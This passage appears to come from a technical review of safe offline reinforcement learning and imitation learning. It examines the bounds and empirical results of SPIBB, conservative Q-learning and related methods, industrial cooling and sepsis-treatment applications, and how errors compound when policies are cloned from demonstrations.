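For a gridworld with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 with δ = 0.05 requires about 8.2 million observations of each state-action pair. SPIBB's own theorem has a larger constant and requires a threshold of about 33 million if the predicted improvement is left out of the bound. The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. At a threshold of 20, the error term in ζ is about 128, compared with a maximum return of 1.

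The theorem therefore does not explain why SPIBB was safe in these experiments. The evidence for small thresholds is that they worked in simulated tasks. There, the researchers could see which thresholds were safe by computing each policy's true value, but an operator who has only a log cannot do this.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tried to apply the theorem as stated. Their test problem, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline's value was 29.5, and to guarantee a loss of no more than 8, SPIBB needed a threshold of about 1.8 million. With that threshold, SPIBB would have returned the baseline unchanged on any log much smaller than 10 million steps, so they left it out of the test.

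Much of the excess comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions. The proof covers the case where the estimation errors at every step all push the value in the same harmful direction. The term 2^|S| also comes from assuming that any action could lead to any state, while a move in the gridworld can only end on the same square or a neighbouring one.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the second source of excess by replacing each step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the next state was s₁, the second is whether it was s₂ if it wasn't s₁, and so on. Each question has two answers, so 2^|S| becomes 2². The chain adds artificial states, up to |S|²|A| in total, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. The required count therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in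 proportion to it. The chain exists only in the proof, and the algorithm doesn't change. A second bound uses the beta distribution to bound each yes-or-no probability more tightly.

The formulas give these thresholds for 4 actions and the same ζ, δ, γ and maximum return as above, without the predicted improvement:

| Bound | 25 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB theorem | 33 million | 101 million |
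| Yes-or-no chain | 18 million | 22 million |
| Yes-or-no chain with beta distribution | 13 million | 17 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such counts are still infeasible. To measure the practical benefit of their bounds, they ran SPIBB with an ordinary small threshold, calculated the ζ that the original theorem gave for it, and found the lower threshold that gave the same ζ under their own bounds. In the gridworld, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original. The savings were similar in Wet Chicken and in a resource-gathering task with 376 states. However, the guarantee that the two versions share is too weak to be useful.

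### Pooling observations

Data are more informative when different situations are known to follow the same rule. In a slippery gridworld, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* adds this knowledge to SPIBB. The user states which transition probabilities are equal without having to know their values, and the algorithm pools the corresponding counts before comparing them with N∧.

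The paper also describes a way to discard actions before looking at any data. If the best possible outcome of one action is worse than the worst possible outcome of another, no optimal policy takes the first action, whatever the probabilities are.

The tests of both ideas used 1,024 logs of each size and a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in a gridworld and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Discarding actions reduced it by about two orders of magnitude in other tasks. A more exact way of finding useless actions was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single action in a single state, and another stopped without an answer after twelve.

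However, the worst runs fell further below the baseline with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB, because one wrong estimate affected many states. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these drops in the rock-paper-scissors game and kept the savings. All the losses were within the theorem's tolerance, but at a threshold of 200 that tolerance was about 41 points in a twenty-round game.

Pooling also weakens the protection that kept the pump's closing actions at zero. An action may reach the threshold through records from other states, and the new policy can then take it where the baseline never did. A learner could discover something like the slow closing of the valve this way, but pooling is safe only if the user is right about which situations are alike.

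### Changing uncertain actions a little

With a threshold of 50, an action recorded 49 times can't gain any probability, and an action recorded 50 times can gain all that is available. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this sharp cutoff with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any policy that satisfies the following condition in every state:

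Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

The sum is over actions, and ε is now the size of the budget. The error bound e(s, a) is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), so changes to actions with few records use up the budget faster. In the pump example, moving probability from venting a little to bypass uses 3.7 times as much of the budget as moving the same amount to venting a lot. The closing actions have no records, so their error bounds are infinite and their probabilities cannot change.

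On random tasks with strong baselines, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst 1 percent. Nadjahi and colleagues also gave a safety proof, which assumes that uncertainty grows slowly enough that the expected error bound at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current one.

Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of four end states with equal probability. If the log contains 100 visits to the first state, it contains about 25 to each end state. Error bounds are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so the end states' bounds are about twice as large as the first state's. The assumption allows them to be only 1.05 times as large when the discount factor γ is 0.95. Even two equally likely end states would violate it. On Nadjahi and colleagues' random tasks,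 Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

The proof therefore doesn't establish that Soft-SPIBB is safe, though the method may still be safe. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by adding a second condition. In every state, the new policy's actions must score at least as well as the baseline's, judged by the returns that followed them in the log. If those returns are independent, the loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return.

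With a realistic log, the repaired version can give a meaningful guarantee but only a small improvement. In Wet Chicken, a budget of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 8. With logs of 5,000 steps, the worst 1 percent of policies averaged 29.6, about the same as the baseline's 29.5. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a concentration inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. The best policy for this problem has a value of about 43.

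When Scholl and colleagues tuned the same algorithm for performance, the best settings were a budget of 1 and δ = 1. At δ = 1 the theorem gives no protection, because the guarantee may fail with probability 1. SPIBB likewise performed well only with thresholds too small for its theorem to give any protection.

### When nobody can look up the baseline

If the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* uses the observed frequency N(s, a)/N(s) instead, where N(s) is the number of visits to the state. The resulting policy has a guarantee relative to the true baseline, but the tolerance grows by

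(2R_max/(1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of runs in the log, R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward, and 2δ′ is added to the failure probability. Raising N∧ does not reduce this term. In the gridworld, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs.

In practice the loss was much smaller. On random tasks, the estimated baseline gave slightly better average results than the true one. The loss was clearer in the helicopter results. The table gives the average score over 1,000 logs and the share of policies that beat the true baseline's average of 2.27. The copy of the baseline is a neural network trained to predict the baseline's actions.

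| Method | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the baseline, used alone | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3%) |
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.85 (93%) | 3.34 (99%) |
| SPIBB with the copy | 2.29 (58%) | 2.97 (97%) |
| Soft-SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.99 (99%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft-SPIBB with the copy | 2.48 (76%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Unrestricted deep Q-network | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (8%) |

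With a small log, SPIBB using a copy of the baseline did worse than the true baseline 42 percent of the time. It still did far better than the copy alone, so learning from the rewards made up for much of the copying error.

Estimated baselines carry a further risk that average scores don't show. In a state that never appears in the log, the frequency estimate assigns every action the same probability. A real baseline might reliably avoid closing the valve fast in such a state, but with five actions available, the estimated baseline would close it fast one time in five. An operator concerned about catastrophes needs a safer rule for states missing from the log, such as shutting the system down, if that is itself safe.

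### Restricting the policy or lowering the values

SPIBB and related methods limit which policies the learner may choose. Other methods instead lower the estimated value of actions that appear rarely in the data. Scholl and colleagues compared the two approaches over 10,000 repetitions on random tasks and on Wet Chicken, with each method tuned for the task. The methods that lowered values had the best average performance, especially on large datasets. The methods that restricted the policy generally did better in the worst 1 percent of runs, most clearly when data were scarce.

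## Conservative offline reinforcement learning

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, or an estimate of them, but conservative offline reinforcement learning can work from the log alone. A learned value function overestimates some of the actions missing from the log, and a learner that picks the highest-valued action tends to pick those. Conservative methods address this problem by lowering the values of rarely recorded actions or by restricting the policy.

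### How maximization selects errors

Q-learning fits its estimate Q(s, a) to a target that it computes from the next recorded state:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that do not appear there in the log. A neural network estimates values for those actions by extrapolating from what it has learned, and the log contains no data to correct the estimates. An online learner would try the actions and correct its estimates from the results.

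Even errors that average out to zero lead to overestimation. Suppose five actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the five estimates is about 0.12 too high on average. The target for the previous state includes this excess, and the maximum taken there adds another 0.12. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.99, the excess builds up to about 11.5.

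In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured overestimation on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by comparing the value each method predicted for its policy with the return the policy earned. A common precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. With two networks, the predictions were still too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion, depending on the dataset, and with twenty they were too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000. Values for actions missing from the data were also inflated after training on a million samples, so a large dataset does not by itself solve the problem.

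### Planning for the worst plausible model

One remedy is to consider every model of the environment that the log has not ruled out. Each estimated transition distribution P̂(· | s, a) comes with an error bound e(s, a), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). The plausible set Ξ contains every model whose transition probabilities differ from the estimates by a total of at most e(s, a), for each state and action. A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy that does best under the worst model in this set:

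max over π of [ min over P in Ξ of V(π, P) ]

Robust planning can reject a policy that is clearly better than the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* gives an example with two states, one well understood and one whose outcome may be very good or very bad. The baseline takes the best action in the uncertain state but gives up a reward of 1 in the other. Its return is therefore either 10 or −10, while the optimal policy's return is either 11 or −9. A planner that requires proof of improvement compares the optimal policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and keeps the baseline.

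No single model produces both of those numbers, so the paper compares the two policies within the same model:

max over π of [ min over P in Ξ of ( V(π, P) − V(π_b, P) ) ]

In the example, the difference is 1 under every plausible model, so the planner accepts the optimal policy. The baseline scores 0 against itself, so the best score is never negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline whenever the true model lies in Ξ.

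Under this formulation, the best policy may have to randomize. If one action gains 1 under the first plausible model and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse, a coin flip between them guarantees an expected gain of ½, while either action alone guarantees none. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. The paper's practical algorithm assumes that the baseline's own transitions are known exactly, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust one. This assumption is plausible when the baseline has produced a long log, but the safety proof no longer covers errors in those transitions.

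In a simulated website where actions moved customers between states, the practical algorithm was reliably safe and did much better than the alternatives when samples were few. Simply optimizing the estimated model sometimes gave a policy far worse than the baseline. A second test involved trading electricity with a battery. The battery's physics were known, so the learner had to estimate only how ten price levels follow one another, instead of the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs. The algorithm did best in most cases, though the results average only five runs.

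### Lower confidence bounds

When each decision pays off immediately, a learner can be pessimistic by scoring each action by a lower confidence bound (LCB):

LCB(a) = r̂(a) − √( ln(|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here r̂(a) is the observed mean payoff and |A| is the number of actions. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality for averages of observations between 0 and 1. Dividing δ by |A| makes all the bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ. For the pump, δ = 0.05 split over five actions gives ln(5/0.05) = 4.61.

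| Action | Records | Observed mean | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent a little | 700 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Vent a lot | 290 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Bypass | 10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Venting a lot wins. Bypass has the lowest bound despite having the highest average, and it would win if it kept that average over 28 records. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* uses a slightly larger, two-sided penalty, which lowers the bounds to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.29. The paper gives an action with no records a mean of 0 and a penalty of 1, so both closing actions score −1.

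The importance-sampling test gave almost the same policy a lower bound of only 0.44, because a fifth of the log went to searching and the importance weights added variance. A bound of 0.51 doesn't prove an improvement on the baseline's 0.53, but it is enough for an operator who tolerates a loss of 0.02.

In tasks with many steps, the learner subtracts a penalty b(s, a), again proportional to 1/√N(s, a), each time it updates a value:

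Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A plan that passes through several poorly recorded states therefore accumulates several penalties.

### Coverage and the speed of learning

How well a pessimistic learner does depends on how well the log covers the policy it is trying to match. The coverage coefficient C* is the largest value of

d*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d*(s, a) is the discounted share of steps on which the target policy is in state s and takes action a, and μ(s, a) is the share of the log with that state and action. The target is usually the optimal policy. A C* of 1 means that the target policy itself produced the log. What the log shows about actions outside the target policy doesn't enter the ratio.

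For the pump, the policy "always vent a lot" has a coefficient of 1/0.29, or about 3.4. The truly optimal policy, closing slowly, has an infinite one, so no theorem of this kind promises anything about it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner falls short of a target action by at most

2 √( C* ln(2|A|/δ) / N )

where N is the total number of records. For venting a lot, with 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, this is 0.27. The learner actually made the right choice, but guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.02 would take about 183,000 records.

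The paper's main results describe how the average shortfall shrinks as the log grows. In the table, S is the number of states. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, and the last two rows also omit the effect of γ.

| Task | Shortfall of the pessimistic learner | Where no method can do better |
|---|---|---|
| One state, immediate payoffs | √(C*/N) | C* of 2 or more |
| Several states, immediate payoffs | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | Every C* |
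| Many steps, near-expert log | S/N | C* up to about 1 + 1/N |
| Many steps, other logs | √(SC*/N) | C* clearly above 1, such as 1.1 |

Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes ten times as much data at the 1/N rate and a hundred times as much at the 1/√N rate.

A near-expert log gives the faster rate because the expert's action dominates the records in most states. That action gets a small penalty and the rare alternatives get large ones, so the learner picks it without measuring its advantage. The learner then errs mainly in states where the expert's action never appears in the log, and the weight of those states falls as 1/N. When the log contains many records of inferior actions, the learner has to compare averages, whose errors shrink only as 1/√N.

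With one state and C* below 2, copying the most frequent action does even better, with an error that falls exponentially with the number of records. No single penalty setting makes the pessimistic learner optimal both below and above C* = 2. With several states, copying the most frequent action can keep failing however many records the same source provides, because the wrong action may be the most frequent one in a share C* − 1 of the states.

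For tasks with many steps, the proofs do not show that the learner is optimal when the logs are close to expert but not extremely close. The paper conjectures that it is optimal there too. The effect of the horizon is also unsettled. For example, with 25 states, γ = 0.99, C* = 2 and a target shortfall of 10 out of a maximum return of 100, the guarantee requires about 5 billion records and the theoretical minimum is about 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

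### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network has no table of counts from which to calculate a penalty. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, changes the training objective instead. The learner minimizes

½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ] + α ( E[Q(s, a) for a from π] − E[Q(s, a) for a from the log] )

The first term is ordinary value fitting. The second pushes down the values of actions the new policy is likely to take and pushes up the values of recorded actions. If the network overestimates an unrecorded action, the policy becomes more likely to take it, so the second term pushes its value down harder.

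For a single decision, and without a neural network, the solution is

Q(a) = r̂(a) − α ( π(a)/π_b(a) − 1 )

where π_b is the behaviour policy. An action loses value if the new policy takes it more often than the log does, and gains value if the new policy takes it less often. Individual values can therefore be too high, but averaging them over the new policy always subtracts something. Kumar and colleagues prove that this average is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every recorded state, provided that α is large enough to outweigh sampling error.

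In the pump example, CQL's policy depends strongly on α. For each α, the table gives the policy that maximizes the observed payoff minus CQL's penalty, computed exactly.

| α | Vent a little | Vent a lot | Bypass | CQL's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
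| 0.002 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A large α leaves the baseline almost unchanged, while a small one lets the lucky bypass records largely determine the policy. As α shrinks, the estimated value keeps rising, but the true value rises only to 0.59 and then falls to 0.45. An operator who chose α to maximize the estimate would therefore choose the worst policy in the table.

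Unlike a lower confidence bound, this penalty depends on the proportions of actions in the log, not their counts. A log a thousand times longer with the same mix of actions gets the same penalty, so α has to be reduced as data accumulate, which Kumar and colleagues' theory also requires.

They also prove a safe-improvement theorem of the same form as SPIBB's. Its baseline is the mixture of policies that produced the log. If half the records come from a careful operator and half from a careless one, the guarantee is relative to that mixture, which may be much worse than the careful operator.

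In experiments, CQL also gained most on mixed logs. Kumar and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of logged data from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On logs that combined random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5 on three robots, while the best of the other methods scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. Its advantage was small or absent on logs from a single policy. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1 percent of the usual data, CQL scored about 14,000 and the best competing method scored 384.

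Those results do not hold for every mixture. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the share of random records on two of the same robots and found that CQL did worse as that share grew. CQL penalizes distance from the behaviour policy, and a good policy is further from the behaviour policy when most of the records are random.

### Staying near the recorded actions

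Other methods restrict the policy instead of changing the values. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a model to estimate how likely each action is in the log for a given state, and the learner chooses only among actions with a high enough estimated probability. In a version for discrete actions, an action qualifies if its probability is at least some fraction, such as 0.3, of the most common action's. For the pump, venting a lot qualifies with a ratio of 0.29/0.70 = 0.41, and bypass fails with 0.014. BCQ therefore chooses venting a lot, for a value of 0.60. However, the rule depends on proportions, so an action that appears once in a state with two records qualifies.

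TD3+BC adds imitation to an existing algorithm for continuous actions, such as the angle of a valve. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, write its objective in a form equivalent to maximizing

λ Q(s, π(s))/C − ‖π(s) − a‖²/n

averaged over the recorded states and actions. C rescales the values, n is the number of action dimensions, and λ sets how much value counts against closeness to the log. Choi and colleagues show that the second term in effect pulls the policy towards the average recorded action in each state. This can be dangerous when the log contains two good alternatives. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average action is to drive straight into it.

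Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It fits a state value V(s) to the values of the recorded actions by minimizing

E[ w (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]

where the weight w is κ when Q is above V and 1 − κ when it is below. At κ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As κ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The learner then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. For the pump, V is 0.53 at κ = 0.5, 0.58 at κ = 0.9 and 0.66 at κ = 0.99. The limit is 0.80, the lucky average for bypass. IQL thus keeps out the closing actions but has no special protection against actions with few records.

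To obtain a policy, IQL imitates the log but gives more weight to actions with higher values. Ideally, this makes π(a | s) proportional to

π_b(a | s) × exp( h (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

where h is the strength of the improvement. With h = 10, the pump's value rises slightly, to 0.54. With h = 20, bypass gets 59 percent of the probability and the value falls to 0.50, below the baseline.

### Choosing the strength of conservatism

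Each of these methods has a setting, such as α, λ or h, that can strongly affect the results. Choi and colleagues tested TD3+BC on nine D4RL tasks with many values of λ, and compared it with a chain of four policies in which each stays close to the one before. The third column counts the combinations of task and setting in which TD3+BC averaged less than 20.

| Weight on value (λ) | TD3+BC, mean score | TD3+BC, scores below 20 | Four-policy chain, mean score |
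|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 66.6 | 0% | 69.1 |
| 3 to 20 | 41.9 | 28% | 79.9 |
| 20 to 80 | 19.3 | 67% | 41.4 |

Too much caution reduced performance only slightly in these tests, whereas too little ruined most policies. TD3+BC still averaged 62.6 at λ = 0.2, which keeps the policy very close to the log. An operator who has to guess should therefore choose a more cautious setting, at least if the real task resembles these benchmarks.

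As with SPIBB's threshold, an operator without a simulator has to choose the settings by off-policy evaluation or a limited trial on the real system.

### What remains provable with neural networks

The guarantees for robust planning and lower confidence bounds cover tasks with finitely many states, where the learner can count records. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* also assumes the records are independent draws, but in a real log each state leads to the next.

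CQL's lower bound extends to linear value functions and, under an approximation suited to very wide networks, to some neural networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work. Their basic derivation assumes that the log contains every action in every recorded state, which is false even for the pump. With practical networks, CQL's bound is therefore a heuristic with some empirical support. On the three Hopper datasets, CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 below the true values, while those of BEAR, a method that constrains the policy, were 4 to 1,399 above them.

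BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL have no general guarantee of matching the baseline when they use neural networks. Choi and colleagues prove a conditional result for their chains of policies. The improvement is at least a term for how far the policy has moved, minus the optimization errors, minus 2ε. Here ε is the largest error, across the policies along the chain, in the objective estimated from the learned values. But ε depends partly on actions that the log doesn't contain, so one cannot verify from the log alone that it is small.

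### Live trials in industry

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned policy in two server rooms of a working commercial data centre in China, where it set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units. Cooling takes 30 to 40 percent of the energy in a typical data centre, and servers must not overheat. The policy learned from about 320,000 samples recorded while conventional controllers ran the cooling, covering 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other.

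The method resembles TD3+BC but adds a model of heat flow that respects time-reversal symmetry. The reward penalized energy use and temperatures above the limits. Before letting a policy control anything, the researchers evaluated candidates on the log and inspected their proposed actions. The operator then let the policy control four units per room, later six, and finally all ten or eleven.

Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the cooling units used 14 to 21 percent less energy, relative to the servers' consumption, than under the conventional controllers, and the researchers saw no temperature violations. They compared periods with similar server loads in a live trial that was not randomized, and the largest savings came from comparing October and November with May. Separate before-and-after tests in the autumn also showed a clear drop in relative energy use while the incoming water temperature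 stayed stable, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The safety record is encouraging but short. Assuming violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every four weeks (670 hours). The conventional controllers also stayed within the limit during a 14-day comparison, so the trial shows that the policy saved energy without visible harm but does not show that it was safer than they were.

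Zhan and colleagues couldn't risk testing rival methods on customers' servers, so they built a small installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. CQL saved energy but did poorly at keeping the temperature within the limit. It estimates the return pessimistically, but that return still lets the learner trade a little overheating for lower energy use. Zhan and colleagues' own policy never broke the limit, even though its reward allowed the same trade.

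*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent in an earlier live trial on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. Learning from offline data and satisfying constraints were among the main difficulties. Such trials remain uncommon, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced further than the evidence from deployment. Two of the researchers behind the data-centre trial had earlier helped to develop DeepThermal, which applies offline reinforcement learning to combustion in thermal power plants.

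### Treatment policies judged on old records

Much medical evidence is retrospective. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, 2025) describes a method for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Yan argues that penalizing unusual actions, as CQL does, is not enough, because a series of individually ordinary treatments can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover.

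The method therefore adds two constraints. The first, a "guardian", keeps the whole predicted course of treatment within the region that clinicians' records support. The second limits departures from safe physiological ranges, because the records may contain unsafe treatments. The paper proves that a policy satisfying both constraints stays in the safe, well-supported region and performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data can support.

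On MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, the estimated mortality under the learned policy was 78 percent lower than under the clinicians' decisions, and the estimated reward was 51 percent higher. No patient received treatment under this policy, so the figures are predictions and are subject to the problems of off-policy evaluation. Doctors also choose treatments partly for reasons that are not in the records. If they give a strong drug mainly to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, the drug will appear more harmful than it is, and a policy that avoids it will appear to save lives.

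A real reduction of 78 percent would be extraordinary for a change in the doses of existing treatments, so much of the estimated gain probably comes from such errors. A trial could begin as the data-centre trial did, with the policy only proposing actions and clinicians comparing them with their own.

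## Imitating demonstrations and inferring their constraints

The methods described so far learn from logs that include rewards, but often no rewards have been recorded. Imitation learning needs only demonstrations, which can be easier to provide. A driver, for example, can show how to merge onto a motorway far more easily than she can assign a reward to each moment of the manoeuvre.

Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each demonstrated situation. Trained on the pump's records, cloning reproduces the baseline. The copy never closes the valve, but it doesn't vent a lot more often either, because its training data has no payoffs to favour venting.

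Most tasks have too many situations for a learner to copy a policy exactly. In the helicopter test of SPIBB, for example, a neural network trained to copy the baseline did worse than the baseline.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the pump's operator always kept the pressure between 4 and 6 bar. One poor action by the copy lets the pressure rise to 7 bar, which no demonstration covers. The copy's next action is therefore little better than a guess and may push the pressure even higher.

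Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average chance per step that the copy errs in the situations the expert reaches. Over T steps, the chance of at least one error is at most Tε. After an error, the copy may pay the full cost on every remaining step, which is at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most

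T × Tε = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001, this bound is 10 over 100 steps and 1,000 over 1,000 steps, which is the highest possible cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight because the cost grows this fast on some problems.

Even one catastrophe is too many, so the chance that the imitating policy leaves the expert's path matters more than how much worse it performs afterward. If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation and never causes a catastrophe, the imitating policy can cause one only after making an error. With an error rate of ε per step, the probability of an error within T steps is at most Tε. For an error rate of 0.001, that is at most 10 percent over 100 steps.

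### When longer tasks are no harder

Much of the penalty for long tasks comes from counting errors one step at a time. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models. The learner minimizes

Σ ln( 1/π(a | s) )

over all the demonstrated steps. For a single run, a low sum means that the policy gives a high probability to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits entire runs.

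The proof looks at the first disagreement. Until the copy and a deterministic expert choose different actions, they pass through the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and errors are not amplified when the copy takes over. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's value falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

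Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, R is the range of possible returns, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the run doesn't appear.

The learner never sees the reward, so the result holds for any reward with that range. If the reward is 1 for a run without a catastrophe and 0 for a run with one, the formula limits how much more often the copy causes a catastrophe than the expert does. For 25 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, about 35,000 demonstrated runs keep the difference below 1 percentage point, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. Keeping it below one in 100,000 would take about 35 million runs.

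The theorem assumes that the expert is among the policies the learner can represent. If the expert sometimes randomizes, the shortfall generally shrinks only as 1/√n. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with the length of the task, which brings the penalty back.

Foster and colleagues also cloned experts on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. After they adjusted for the larger total reward in longer tasks, the copy's shortfall relative to the expert did not increase with task length in either.

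### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle can take any value, so a learner almost never copies it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this undermines the argument about first disagreements. A learner may estimate a deterministic expert's action to within 1/n from n examples and still disagree slightly with the expert every time.

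They then construct tasks on which small differences grow exponentially. The systems look harmless, because the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both with the expert in control and with nobody in control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Yet for any learner that also returns a smooth policy of a simple kind, there is a task in the family where the error in operation is at least proportional to

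1.05^T × (the error achievable on the expert's own situations)

up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

The proof resembles the Heaven or Hell problem. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilize one destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it isn't what the expert does. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, even when the learner knows the rewards, because it restricts only the kind of policy the learner produces.

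More elaborate policies can escape the construction. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and executes them without looking at the state. A diffusion policy draws its actions from a generative model, so its randomness can vary with the situation. In a simulation of a hard case, ordinary cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Random actions still ended up closer to the expert's path than any learned policy did. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough and the expert keeps the system stable.

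| Setting, with a deterministic expert | Growth of the worst-case loss with T |
|---|---|
| Counting wrong actions, reward up to 1 per step | T² |
| Log loss, one policy for all steps, fixed range of returns | None |
| Log loss, one policy for all steps, reward up to 1 per step | T |
| Log loss, separate policy for each step, reward up to 1 per step | T² |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth and simple policy | At least 1.05^T, up to a ceiling |

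The exponential result describes a worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. But an operator who has only demonstrations may not be able to tell which kind of system she has, and if the system can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

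If a copy fails in situations that no demonstration covers, an obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations there. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", does this in four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain, and return to step 2.

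The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner's own policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When she can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. After a catastrophe she can't recover, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

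Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the game put the kart back on the track whenever it fell off. Additional demonstration laps did not improve cloning, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell off after fifteen. In a version of Super Mario Bros., cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one.

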